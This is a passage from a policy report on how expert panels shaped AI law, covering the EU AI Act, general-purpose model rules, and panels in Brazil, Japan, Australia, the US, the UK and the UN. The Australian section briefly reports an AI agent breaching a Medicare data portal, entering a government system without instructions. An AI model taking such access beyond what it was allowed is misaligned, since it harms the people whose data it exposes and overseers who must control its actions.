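Six of the seven requirements therefore have substantial counterparts in binding articles of the Act, but most of those articles apply only to high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications or decides who gets a loan. The group had written its guidelines for AI in general. For systems below the high-risk level, Article 95 encourages companies to adopt voluntary codes of conduct and lists the EU's ethical guidelines as a possible source for them.

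The enforcement system also came from outside the group. The Commission adapted it from EU product safety law, which already covered goods such as toys and lifts. Under that law, a manufacturer shows that its product meets the legal requirements before selling it, technical standards fill in the details, and national authorities can take unsafe products off the market. For most of the high-risk uses listed in the AI Act, the developer does the conformity check itself. In that respect, the law is closer to the group's self-assessment checklist than one might expect of binding rules, although a developer now risks a fine if it does the check badly.

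The Act credits the group in its recitals, the numbered paragraphs that precede a law's articles and explain its aims. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but recitals impose no duties of their own. Under Recital 7, the common rules should take the guidelines into account, along with other texts. Recital 27 names the group and lists all seven requirements, but describes them as "non-binding ethical principles" and recommends them as a basis for voluntary codes.

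The European Parliament had wanted to go further. In June 2023 it voted for an article that would have required everyone who developed or used AI covered by the Act to make their best efforts to follow a set of general principles. These matched all of the seven requirements except accountability. The article was dropped in negotiations with the national governments, which share the power to pass EU laws with the Parliament.

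### The dispute over red lines

According to Metzinger, the group first asked him and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to define "red lines", things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. The two held several workshops and drew up a list. Klöver and Fanta report that industry members then pressed to have the phrase "red lines" removed from the entire document. Both that phrase and the word "non-negotiable" were removed. The final guidelines describe such uses as "critical concerns" and ask developers to weigh conflicts between principles and document their decisions.

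Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, also a member, told Klöver and Fanta much the same. She said Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of the technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE, had made sure the phrase disappeared. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment on this. In DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019), she called the guidelines a breakthrough and credited the diversity of the group. Haggstrom had helped Metzinger with passages that the group did not use, and his paper *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019) expressed the same disappointment as Metzinger's.

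These witnesses were all on the losing side, but their accounts agree, and the final text is consistent with them. The timing of the softening is less clear. Inside Privacy's *EU Working Group Publishes Draft Guidance on AI Ethics* shows that the December 2018 draft already used the milder phrase "critical concerns", and that the members had apparently not fully agreed even on those. So at least part of the softening probably happened before the public consultation.

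Metzinger called the practice "ethics washing", which he defined in slides from March 2019 as organising ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace regulation. In extracts from an April 2019 article, reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he described the guidelines as a compromise he was not proud of, but also as the best text in the world on the subject. He thought that, realistically, only the next Commission could draw convincing red lines.

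Five years later, the AI Act did contain prohibitions. Here is how it treats the four examples that Klöver and Fanta give from Metzinger's list.

| Proposed red line | What the AI Act does |
|---|---|
| Scoring of citizens | Bans social scoring by governments and companies if it leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated setting |
| Automatic identification by facial recognition | Bans live identification by police in public places, with exceptions such as searches for missing people and imminent terrorist threats; also bans building facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping |
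| AI systems that operate in disguise | Requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI, unless this is obvious; bans harmful manipulation |
| Research on autonomous weapons | Nothing, because the Act excludes military uses |

Only the first of these examples ended up close to an outright ban. But the Act also forbids several other practices, such as emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and using only someone's personality or profile to predict that they will commit a crime. A company that breaks a prohibition can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

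Metzinger's charge that the guidelines were diluted is convincing. But the AI Act still included prohibitions. The expert group, with the same large share of industry members, asked for a ban on mass scoring less than three months after it had deleted the red lines. Companies may have found this easy to accept because few of them sold such systems in Europe. Facial recognition did have buyers, and the exceptions for it owe much to national governments that wanted to keep the technology for their police.

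The outcome also does little to support the case for panels, because most of the pressure for prohibitions came from elsewhere. Three months before the Commission published its proposal, campaign groups urged it to include prohibitions (EDRi, *Civil society call for the introduction of red lines*, 2021). The proposal contained four. During the negotiations, the Parliament and the national governments added more and widened the ban on social scoring to cover companies. In California, by contrast, legislators removed the outside audits after experts had endorsed independent assessment. Lawmakers can strengthen or weaken what experts recommend, and their choice seems to depend more on who is lobbying them than on what the experts wrote.

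The charge of delay also has some support. Klöver and Fanta report that the group stopped discussing new laws in November 2018 because it feared it would not finish the guidelines in time. DIGITALEUROPE, which saw little need for stricter laws, could only gain from the pause. But the group delivered its policy recommendations in June 2019, as the Commission had asked, so the pause caused a delay of months at most.

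### The rules for general-purpose models

The group gave lawmakers almost nothing on the kind of AI that now causes most concern about catastrophic risk. Metzinger and others had drafted a section on long-term dangers, including the possibility that very intelligent systems would become independent of people. Klöver and Fanta report that two other academics in the group, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw if the section stayed in. The group reduced it to a footnote, which recorded that many members thought such risks unrealistic. Industry was not solely to blame for the cut, if at all. Smuha writes that the public comments on artificial general intelligence were as divided as the members.

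The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. It sorted AI systems by their intended use, and a model that can write poems, computer code or medical advice has no single intended use. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) explains that the Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, added the chapter during negotiations.

Slovenia, which chaired the Council of the European Union in late 2021, proposed a text of the AI Act that mentioned general-purpose AI mainly to exempt it. France took over the chair in 2022 and proposed real duties. Campaigners, including the Future of Life Institute, had been asking for such duties, while OpenAI argued to officials that its general-purpose systems should not automatically count as high-risk. In December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Council agreed that some of the high-risk requirements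 should apply to general-purpose systems in an adapted form.

The Parliament wanted separate duties for the models, and voted for them in June 2023 under its two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache. France had by then become sceptical. In November 2023 it joined Germany and Italy in proposing that developers follow codes of conduct, at first without penalties. France had a promising developer to protect in Mistral, and Germany had one in Aleph Alpha. The Parliament's negotiators refused to give up binding rules, and the two sides reached a compromise in December.

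Under the compromise, developers of general-purpose models must prepare technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Developers of the most capable models must also test them for "systemic" risks, reduce those risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Outside experts drafted a code of practice to go with these duties.

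Recital 110 lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the possible systemic risks. This is close to the danger that the expert group had moved to a footnote five years earlier. The group could hardly have foreseen ChatGPT in 2019, but one member had raised the underlying worry, and his colleagues' scepticism kept it out of the main text. The group's mandate had ended by the time lawmakers needed advice on general-purpose models.

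### What the Commission intended anyway

The Commission's strategy of April 2018, two months before the expert group began work, already aimed at an "adequate ethical and legal framework" for AI. However, Smuha describes a plan at that stage to assess whether existing rules were good enough, not a decision to write a new statute.

Ursula von der Leyen made the firm promise in July 2019, while seeking the Parliament's approval as Commission president. She said that in her first 100 days she would propose legislation on the human and ethical implications of AI. The group had published its recommendations three weeks earlier, so they might have encouraged her. But she also wanted votes from a Parliament where many members favored such a law, and that alone could explain the promise. She published the White Paper within the 100 days, but the legislative proposal came 14 months later.

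The group's influence on the content of the law is easier to defend, since the Commission itself named the guidelines as its source. But similar ideas were circulating widely. The experts began from a statement by another Commission advisory body, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, and Smuha mentions parallel work in Denmark, Singapore, Japan and Canada. Without the group, the Commission would probably have found a comparable list of requirements elsewhere. A list that companies had helped to write and hundreds of organisations had tried out would have been harder to find. Such a list was useful to the Commission because it expected industry to call its rules unworkable.

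### The law in December 2026

Most of the articles that grew out of the group's requirements do not apply yet because the EU postponed them in 2026 through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce those duties; disclosure rules for chatbots and deepfakes |
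| 2 December 2026 | A ninth prohibition, on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material; machine-readable marks on the output of content generators already on sale before August |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products (originally 2 August 2027) |

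The Commission proposed the amendment in November 2025. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have taken effect.

The delay was partly due to missing technical standards. The Act states its requirements in general terms, and companies that follow an official standard are presumed to comply. The Commission asked two European standards bodies for the standards for high-risk systems in May 2023. According to the European Parliament's timeline, they missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard by October 2026. National governments were also late. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would be the contact point for enforcement, according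 to Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

Turning "technical robustness" from an expert's phrase into a requirement that companies can test and inspectors can check has taken longer than passing the statute. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. In Raposo's view, the amendment avoided this problem and only gave the EU more time, with changes that were "more cosmetic than real".

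The Commission is now enforcing the rules for general-purpose models, which the group did not supply. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order changes and restrict sales. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). These penalties are much larger than California's, but the unit that evaluates models has only 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

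Those powers came a few weeks too late for the July attack on Hugging Face. Benifei complained that the EU had learned about the attack from a company's blog post. On 24 August the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risks. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such companies, contrasts these requests with the very cooperative approach of the year before. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

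*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their safety incidents: how many there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result. The questions cover incidents in which no one was hurt, unlike most of SB 53's reporting duties. The Commission can fine a company that answers a formal request with false information.

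In an open letter that Uuk summarises, several campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell asked EU leaders to follow the questions with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market. They pointed out that the most demanding duties still depend on what developers declare about their own models, such as how much computation they used and their test results, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check these declarations.

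## AI panels elsewhere: some led to law, others did not

The European Commission both appointed its expert group and wrote the legislative proposal, so the experts did not have to find a sponsor for their advice. Panels elsewhere have reported to governments that were less committed to a law or less able to pass one. Brazil's Senate had a group of lawyers draft a complete statute, but by October 2026 the lower house had not voted on it. Japan passed a law within four months of its experts' report, but the law contains no penalties.

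| Body | Task | Main advice | Legal result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil: commission of jurists, 2022 | Draft an AI bill for the Senate | A risk-based law with bans, individual rights and fines | The Senate passed an amended bill in 2024; still before the Chamber of Deputies in October 2026 |
| Japan: AI Strategy Council and its study group, 2023 to 2025 | Advise the government on AI policy | A law to coordinate policy and look into incidents, with mostly voluntary measures for companies | AI Promotion Act of 2025, in force without penalties |
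| Australia: AI Expert Group, 2024 | Advise on testing, transparency and accountability | Helped the government develop ten mandatory guardrails | None; the government dropped the guardrails in 2025 and was planning new rules in November 2026 |
| United States: National Security Commission on AI, 2018 to 2021 | Advise the president and Congress | Reorganise and fund the government's own work on AI | Several provisions in annual defence acts, mostly binding on the government |
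| New York City: automated decision task force, 2018 to 2019 | Recommend how to oversee city agencies' algorithms | General principles and a central office | An executive order creating a post that the next mayor abolished |
| United Kingdom: two parliamentary committees, 2026 | Examine policy and report to Parliament | New statutory powers over AI, and a regulator | No frontier AI law; a cyber security bill before Parliament |
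| United Nations: scientific panel, 2026 | Assess the evidence on AI | May not prescribe policy | None |

### Brazil's jurists write the bill

In February 2022 the Brazilian Senate created a commission of 18 jurists under Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge on one of the country's highest courts. In 2021 the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, had passed a short AI bill that consisted mostly of principles. The Senate asked the jurists to replace it and two other bills with a single text. They held public hearings and in December 2022 delivered a draft statute with a report of more than 900 pages. The Senate's president, Rodrigo Pacheco, introduced their draft as Bill 2338 in May 2023.

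The jurists' version was much stricter than the Chamber's. It gave people affected by automated decisions the right to an explanation and the right to challenge those decisions. It banned certain uses, set tougher requirements for high-risk systems, and allowed fines of up to 50 million reais per violation. A Senate committee then spent more than a year on the text. Senators added rules on paying copyright holders whose works train AI models, but took social networks' recommendation systems off the high-risk list. The full Senate approved the bill on 10 December 2024.

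The Chamber has been slower. In June 2026 its president, Hugo Motta, postponed a vote because deputies were still working on the text and he wanted to talk to the Senate first (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana* adds that Aguinaldo Ribeiro, the deputy responsible for the Chamber's report on the bill, had not finished it. Motta had a practical reason to consult the Senate, because a bill that began there must return if the Chamber amends it, and senators can reject the changes.

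In July, Congress postponed the vote until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). On 1 October, the Senate's news service, Senado Notícias, listed the bill as still under discussion in the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached to it (*Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*, 2026).

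The jurists wrote the draft statute themselves, so nobody else had to turn their principles into clauses. The Senate kept most of their structure. But the Chamber had already chosen a lighter approach in 2021, so the jurists' draft was in effect the Senate's response, and the Chamber does not have to accept it, however well drafted it is.

Some Brazilian AI rules took effect in the meantime. Startupi notes that companies had to adapt immediately to strict demands from the Superior Electoral Court for the 2026 campaign. The court runs Brazil's elections and already had the power to make rules for them, so it didn't have to wait for Bill 2338.

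### Japan's law without penalties

Japan's government set up its AI Strategy Council in May 2023, chaired by Yutaka Matsuo, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo. The next year a study group under the council began to examine whether the country needed an AI law, and it reported on 4 February 2025. The group wanted a law that would create a central government body for AI policy and let the government investigate serious incidents. For most other purposes it preferred existing laws and voluntary guidelines, to avoid discouraging companies from developing or using AI.

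Japan's cabinet approved a bill before the end of February, and parliament passed it on 28 May, 113 days after the report. California took about as long from its panel's final report to Newsom's signature. Japan's governing coalition had no majority in the lower house at the time, so it needed opposition votes. A bill with large fines might well have taken longer.

The AI Promotion Act created a headquarters of all cabinet ministers, led by the prime minister, to prepare a national AI plan. The act requires companies that develop or use AI to cooperate with the government's measures. The government can investigate cases in which AI has violated people's rights and respond with guidance and advice. But the duty to cooperate is not a binding rule, even though it is in a statute, because the act sets no fine for companies that refuse and does not let officials order a company to change or withdraw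 a model.

Companies may still comply. Japanese ministries have long issued "administrative guidance", official requests without legal force that companies usually follow, partly because they will need the ministry's goodwill later. The act gives such requests a firmer basis. They probably work better on domestic companies that deal with the government regularly than on foreign developers with little to lose in Japan.

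The government used this kind of pressure in January 2026, when the Cabinet Office asked the social network X to improve its safeguards because people were using its chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised images of real people. X restricted the feature, but several other governments were threatening it with penalties at the same time, so it is hard to say how much difference Japan's request made. Ordinary Japanese laws on copyright, personal data and crime also apply to AI, and those do carry penalties.

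Counting how many recommendations a government adopts can mislead. Japan would score high on both speed and faithfulness to its experts' advice, because they asked for little that companies would resist. California's panel asked for outside evaluation of companies' safety claims, but most of that did not become law.

### Australia's guardrails

Australia started with stricter plans. After a public consultation, its government concluded in January 2024 that existing laws did not do enough to prevent harm from high-risk AI. The industry minister, Ed Husic, appointed a temporary group of 12 experts to advise on what to require. On 5 September the government published a proposal for ten mandatory guardrails. Organisations that developed or used high-risk AI would have to:

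- make someone accountable for complying with the rules;
- manage risks;
- protect systems and control the quality of their data;
- test models and monitor them after release;
- let people intervene in what a system does;
- tell users when they are dealing with AI;
- give those affected a way to challenge decisions;
- share information with other companies in the supply chain;
- keep records that outsiders could check;
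- assess whether they complied with the other guardrails, and certify it.

The government also proposed to apply the guardrails to the most capable general-purpose models. It left open whether to amend existing laws one by one, pass a framework law that would adapt them together, or write a single AI act. On the same day it published a voluntary standard whose first nine items matched those on the mandatory list. Companies could start following the standard immediately, while the government consulted on the mandatory version.

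No bill followed. Husic lost his post after the May 2025 election, and his successor, Tim Ayres, was less attached to the plan. In August the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, recommended pausing the guardrails until officials had reviewed the gaps in existing law. It feared the guardrails would discourage investment. In December the government published a National AI Plan that relied on existing laws and regulators, with a new AI Safety Institute to test models and advise the regulators.

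The government thus had an expert group advising on how to make AI safer and the Productivity Commission advising on how to make the economy grow faster. Neither could force a decision. Once the minister who had appointed the expert group was gone, nobody in the cabinet had much reason to press its case, and the group itself had been temporary and no longer existed to object.

The subject returned after an OpenAI agent breached a Medicare data portal in June 2026. In November, Information Age reported that the government was planning a crackdown on AI. The 2024 guardrails give drafters a starting point, but they were written mainly for uses that somebody chooses, such as screening job applicants, rather than for an agent that enters a government system without instructions. The guardrail on testing and monitoring might help with such agents if Australia could enforce it against a developer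 in California.

### American defence bills and a city task force

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had much better access to lawmakers. Congress created it in 2018 through the annual act that authorises defence spending. Congressional leaders of both parties chose 12 of its 15 members, and the secretaries of defence and commerce chose the other three. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it.

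The commission made its advice easy to adopt. It sent Congress batches of recommendations as it worked, rather than saving them all for its final report of March 2021, and often included draft statutory language. A sympathetic legislator could add that text to the next defence authorisation act. Congress has passed such an act every year for more than six decades, so a provision included in one is very likely to become law. Most AI bills are not part of an annual act like this and have to compete separately for time on the legislative calendar.

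The act for 2021 contains two examples. The commission had said that the Pentagon's AI centre needed a leader with direct access to the top of the department, and Congress put the centre under the deputy secretary of defence. The commission had also proposed a steering committee on emerging technology, made up of senior defence and intelligence officials, and Congress authorised it. Both reforms passed before the commission published its final report.

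These provisions concern how the government organises itself. They give the Pentagon duties and powers, but contain little about private developers testing models before release. The commission also asked for more spending on AI, which suited the industry that several of its members came from. Its success is therefore better evidence that panels can bring about government reform than that they can produce safety rules that companies must pay for.

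The commission at first did most of its work in private. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, sued, and in 2020 a federal judge ruled that the Federal Advisory Committee Act applied to the commission. It then had to open its meetings to the public.

New York City set up its automated decision systems task force in place of a binding rule. In 2017 James Vacca, a member of the city council, proposed requiring city agencies to publish the source code of algorithms they used to make decisions about people, for instance in policing or in assigning pupils to schools. City officials objected that this could create security risks. The council dropped the requirement and created a task force to study the subject, and Mayor Bill de Blasio appointed its members in May 2018.

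The law that created the task force gave it no power to demand information. Members wanted to examine algorithms the city was using, but officials would not give them a list. In April 2019 two academics on the task force, Julia Stoyanovich and Solon Barocas, complained to the council that they could not write useful recommendations without knowing about actual systems. Members also argued for months over what counted as an automated decision system. City officials worried that a broad definition would include ordinary spreadsheets.

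Its November 2019 report recommended a central office, more public information and better procedures, but left most of the detail to later work. De Blasio created a post for an algorithms officer by executive order, so his successor, Eric Adams, did not need the council's consent to abolish it. Adams did so in 2022 when he reorganised the city's technology agencies.

New York later adopted binding rules on algorithms through ordinary legislation. In 2021 the council passed a law that requires employers to have automated hiring tools independently audited for bias. Another law now requires city agencies to report every year on the algorithmic tools they use, which produces roughly the list that the task force had been unable to get. New York fits the view of panels as a way to delay better than California does, because the council set up the task force in place of a rule that had already been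 proposed.

### Three federal bills

Congress has yet to impose safety duties on frontier developers. *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in the publication Transformer, compared the three main proposals as they stood on 4 December 2026. All three would set up a regulator in the Department of Commerce, provide for model evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stricter state laws.

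| Proposal | Sponsor | What distinguishes it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards | Not law |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model | Not law |
| SAFE AI Act | A discussion draft with one Republican backer | Puts government evaluators inside companies; makes developers liable for models' unintended actions against third parties | Draft, not law |

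These bills will lapse if they have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to introduce them again. Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act, most of its measures would not start for 18 months. The commission that Baird proposed would advise the next Congress, which may well be considering new versions of these bills by the time the commission reports.

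A statute like the MONITOR Act would go well beyond any state law, because California, New York and Illinois all let developers release models without permission. The proposals also address the complaint that three sets of state rules cannot deal with a national security problem. But only one of the three proposals has a Republican supporter, and the president, a Republican who prefers voluntary arrangements, can veto any bill that passes.

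### British legislators ask for a law

Two committees of the British Parliament called for AI legislation in the autumn of 2026. Unlike expert panels, these committees are made up of legislators, who can vote on any resulting bill but depend on expert witnesses for most of the technical knowledge.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has six members from each house, began its inquiry in July 2025 and published its findings on 14 September 2026. According to its report *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), it held ten evidence sessions and received more than 70 written submissions. Its special adviser was Karen Yeung, a professor of law and computer science at the University of Birmingham.

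It found that British law mostly applies when somebody puts an AI system to use, so the responsibility falls on the user. Developers can pass on liability to businesses that know less about the system and are less able to prevent harm. Regulators cannot test a system before its release or stop the release if the risks look unacceptable. In a summary, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee asked for an AI bill with these main parts:

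1. bans on uses that are incompatible with human rights, after a public consultation on which ones;
2. prior approval for some other high-risk systems;
3. a duty on every company in the supply chain to take precautions, graded by its role and by the seriousness of the risk;
4. an obligation to disclose the use of AI that can significantly affect people;
5. a single independent regulator that could write codes of practice and punish breaches.

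This is close to the EU's approach, and the committee was mainly concerned with discrimination, privacy and people's ability to get a remedy. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee paid more attention to frontier models and worked much faster. *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes its hearing on 13 October, when former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explained why they had left over safety. The committee put their evidence to representatives of those two companies, Meta and Google DeepMind the same day, then questioned the AI Security Institute and senior officials. It published its first report 36 days later.

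That report lists ten gaps in the British system. Several correspond to duties that American states have already created, such as mandatory incident reporting and whistleblower protection. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also found that the government has no legal right to examine a model and no power to restrict or halt its deployment. It wanted controls on how companies train models and use them internally before release. It also wanted stronger safeguards for "irreversible release", since a developer that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back. The committee suggested five approaches that might be needed together, including a general duty on developers to prevent harm and an international convention on AI safety.

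The committee's opponents can also cite its report, where the committee says that companies based in the United States and China develop most of the advanced models and are beyond the UK's jurisdictional reach.

### How British ministers have answered

At first ministers avoided a definite answer. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, wrote to the business committee's chair, Liam Byrne, on 23 September that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026). He was less open to legislation at the Labour Party's conference soon afterwards, where he said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026).

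Narayan argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. John Buyers, a lawyer whom Breese quotes, thought this was overstated. Copyright owners may sue a developer that trains on unlicensed material, but no British law forbids training a frontier model as such. The argument also does not apply to models that companies train abroad and sell in Britain.

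The government then turned to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament and tightens the rules for essential services such as health, energy and water. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament on 12 October, Narayan (2026) said ministers were considering how to strengthen the bill against AI-driven attacks and loss of control, for example through near-miss reporting. He also said Britain had kept its early access to the most powerful models after talks with the companies and the US government.

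A week later the government tabled an amendment to help it find out how AI cyber security incidents happen. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that regulations under the act will follow consultation with industry. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the new clause as a very broad power to inspect AI companies and test their systems anywhere in the world. If Smith is right, ministers could impose much of what the business committee wanted without a separate AI bill. But the power would impose no obligations until ministers used it to make rules, and Parliament had not yet passed the bill in late November.

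On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced four principles for AI: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and use for the public good. He had just received a letter from the AI Security Institute warning that AI's abilities could outpace people's ability to control it. He told Parliament's Liaison Committee that the independent experts might even work inside the laboratories. Byrne, who was questioning him, said the principles echoed his own committee's report (transcript in Byrne 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Byrne also asked whether the companies would cooperate, given that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence. Burnham replied that some people in the industry were worried too and had called for intervention.

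*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) describes Burnham's principles as a basis for an international agreement, a "Manchester Compact", during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. He did not propose to put them into a British statute, but in the meantime he asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with testing. The binding measures he mentioned were in the cyber security bill, which would require covered organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours and increase fines. He also created a cabinet committee on AI.

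Six days later Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a new law more directly. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) quotes him as saying it was "not as easy" as passing a law and seeing the risks go away. According to *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026), he thought companies might respond to a legal duty by withholding their best models from Britain, and that compulsory testing before release would be counter-productive. Officials also feared that the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American models if there were a new regulator.

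Reynolds has a reasonable point about bargaining power. A company that dislikes British law could offer its newest model elsewhere first, leaving British businesses and cyber defenders without it for a time. The EU can be more demanding because few companies want to lose its much larger market.

But his claim that no single country could pass such a law is too strong. California has imposed duties on frontier developers by itself, although it has the advantage that many of them are based there. According to Constantin, Byrne answers that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. A duty to report incidents, for instance, would burden a developer little and give it no good reason to leave the market. A power to block releases carries more of the risk that Reynolds describes. He treated the reporting duty and the blocking power much alike, although the committee had listed them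 as separate gaps.

His position also leaves the government dependent on the voluntary access that both committees criticised. If officials value a company's permission too much to risk losing it, they have a reason to avoid conflict with the company, even when its model performs badly in a test. British ministers have accepted much of the committees' account of the problem, and Burnham's principles cover several of the ten gaps, but ministers have so far declined to let an authority enforce those principles against a frontier developer.

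### The United Nations panel

Burnham wants an international agreement, and the United Nations (UN) already has an expert body that could supply evidence for one. The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, not as government representatives. They review existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI, and summarize it each year for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments.

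The resolution that created the panel requires its summary to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". If research shows that outside testing finds dangers that companies' own tests miss, the panel may report this, but it may not tell countries to require outside testing. It has no power to inspect a company or demand data, and its mandate excludes military uses of AI.

Turning such a report into a binding rule would take several more steps than in any national case. Governments would have to negotiate a treaty, enough of them would have to ratify it, and each would usually need a domestic law before it could penalise a company. In February 2026, the General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2. The United States, where most of the leading developers are based, voted against.

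The panel published a preliminary report in July 2026, the month governments were to hold their first Global Dialogue in Geneva. Its 40 members came from different countries and disciplines and had only five months to agree on a contested subject.

There has also been a dispute over members' interests. The resolution requires members to disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts, and allows no more than two members with the same nationality or affiliation. It does not exclude people who work for AI companies. Industry members cannot use the panel to weaken a proposed rule, because the panel cannot propose rules. But members decide which dangers to call well established and which to call speculative, as the EU's expert group did with the loss of human control.

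## Expert reports that became statute in other fields

Many AI panels reported so recently that governments are still deciding what to do with their advice. Expert panels on computer records, gene research, human embryos and self-driving cars reported earlier, so we can compare their recommendations with the rules that followed. The American rules on computer records and gene research mostly bound federal agencies and researchers who took federal money, while Parliament's laws on human embryos and self-driving cars also bound private clinics and companies.

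### Computer records and the Privacy Act of 1974

In 1972 Elliot Richardson, the US Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW), appointed a committee to study what could go wrong when computers kept records about people. His own department ran many such systems. The members included computer scientists, lawyers, social service officials, two state legislators and a union official. Some had worked with the systems they were judging. Most of them probably felt no urgency at first, but they changed their minds after hearing more than 100 witnesses.

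The HEW Advisory Committee on Automated Personal Data Systems published *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens* in July 1973. It proposed a federal Code of Fair Information Practice, based on five principles, for every automated personal data system, government or private. Breaking the code would be an "unfair information practice", subject to criminal penalties and court orders to stop. Individuals could also sue for damages, alone or as a group.

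The committee considered a stronger option, a federal agency that would license every data system. It rejected this because licensing so many different systems would be complicated and expensive, and because it doubted the public would support such a large agency.

Senator Sam Ervin and three colleagues introduced a bill that went further than the committee had. It covered government and private organisations and set up a Federal Privacy Board that could order them to stop violations. Business representatives objected to the cost. Alan Westin, a leading privacy scholar, thought that registering and regulating tens or hundreds of thousands of files of every kind was impractical. Even Richardson, who had appointed the HEW committee, told the senators they had not gathered enough evidence about private business and suggested further study.

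The Senate Committee on Government Operations explained in *Senate Report No. 93-1183* (1974) that it had removed private business from the bill because it lacked the time and staff to investigate each industry. The committee also replaced the board with a commission that could investigate and advise but not regulate. The final law created only a temporary commission to study the subject and report.

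Federal agencies had a much weaker case for exemption. Senators had learned that the Army had kept files on peaceful political protesters, and the Watergate investigation had revealed that officials misused government records against President Nixon's opponents. Nixon resigned seven weeks before the Senate committee reported. Congress passed the Privacy Act in the last days of its session, so hurriedly that the two chambers never appointed a formal committee to reconcile their bills. President Ford signed it on 31 December 1974, about 17 months after the HEW report.

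Bushkin and Schaen (1975), in *History of the Privacy Act of 1974*, matched each of the five principles to duties in the Act:

| Principle proposed in 1973 | What federal agencies have to do |
|---|---|
| No secret record systems | Publish a notice describing each system |
| People can find out what a record says about them and how it is used | Show people their records, and an account of disclosures, on request |
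| Information collected for one purpose is not used for another without consent | Get written consent before disclosing information for an incompatible purpose |
| People can correct their records | Consider requests for corrections and review refusals |
| Record keepers ensure that data are reliable and prevent misuse | Keep records accurate, relevant, timely, complete and secure |

All five principles made it into the Privacy Act, but with many exceptions. The Department of Justice's *Overview of The Privacy Act of 1974 (2020 Edition)* (2020) lists twelve exceptions to the rule on consent. One allows "routine uses", which an agency can largely define itself by publishing a notice. The Act also covers only records that an agency retrieves by a person's name, number or other identifier, so an agency that finds people by searching for their characteristics can avoid most of the Act's duties.

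The Act has no regulator of its own. The president's budget office issues guidance, and people who think an agency has broken the law must sue it. They can win damages only if they prove actual harm and show that the agency acted intentionally or wilfully. The HEW committee had wanted punitive damages as well, to give managers a strong reason to comply. Officials who deliberately break certain rules can also face criminal charges.

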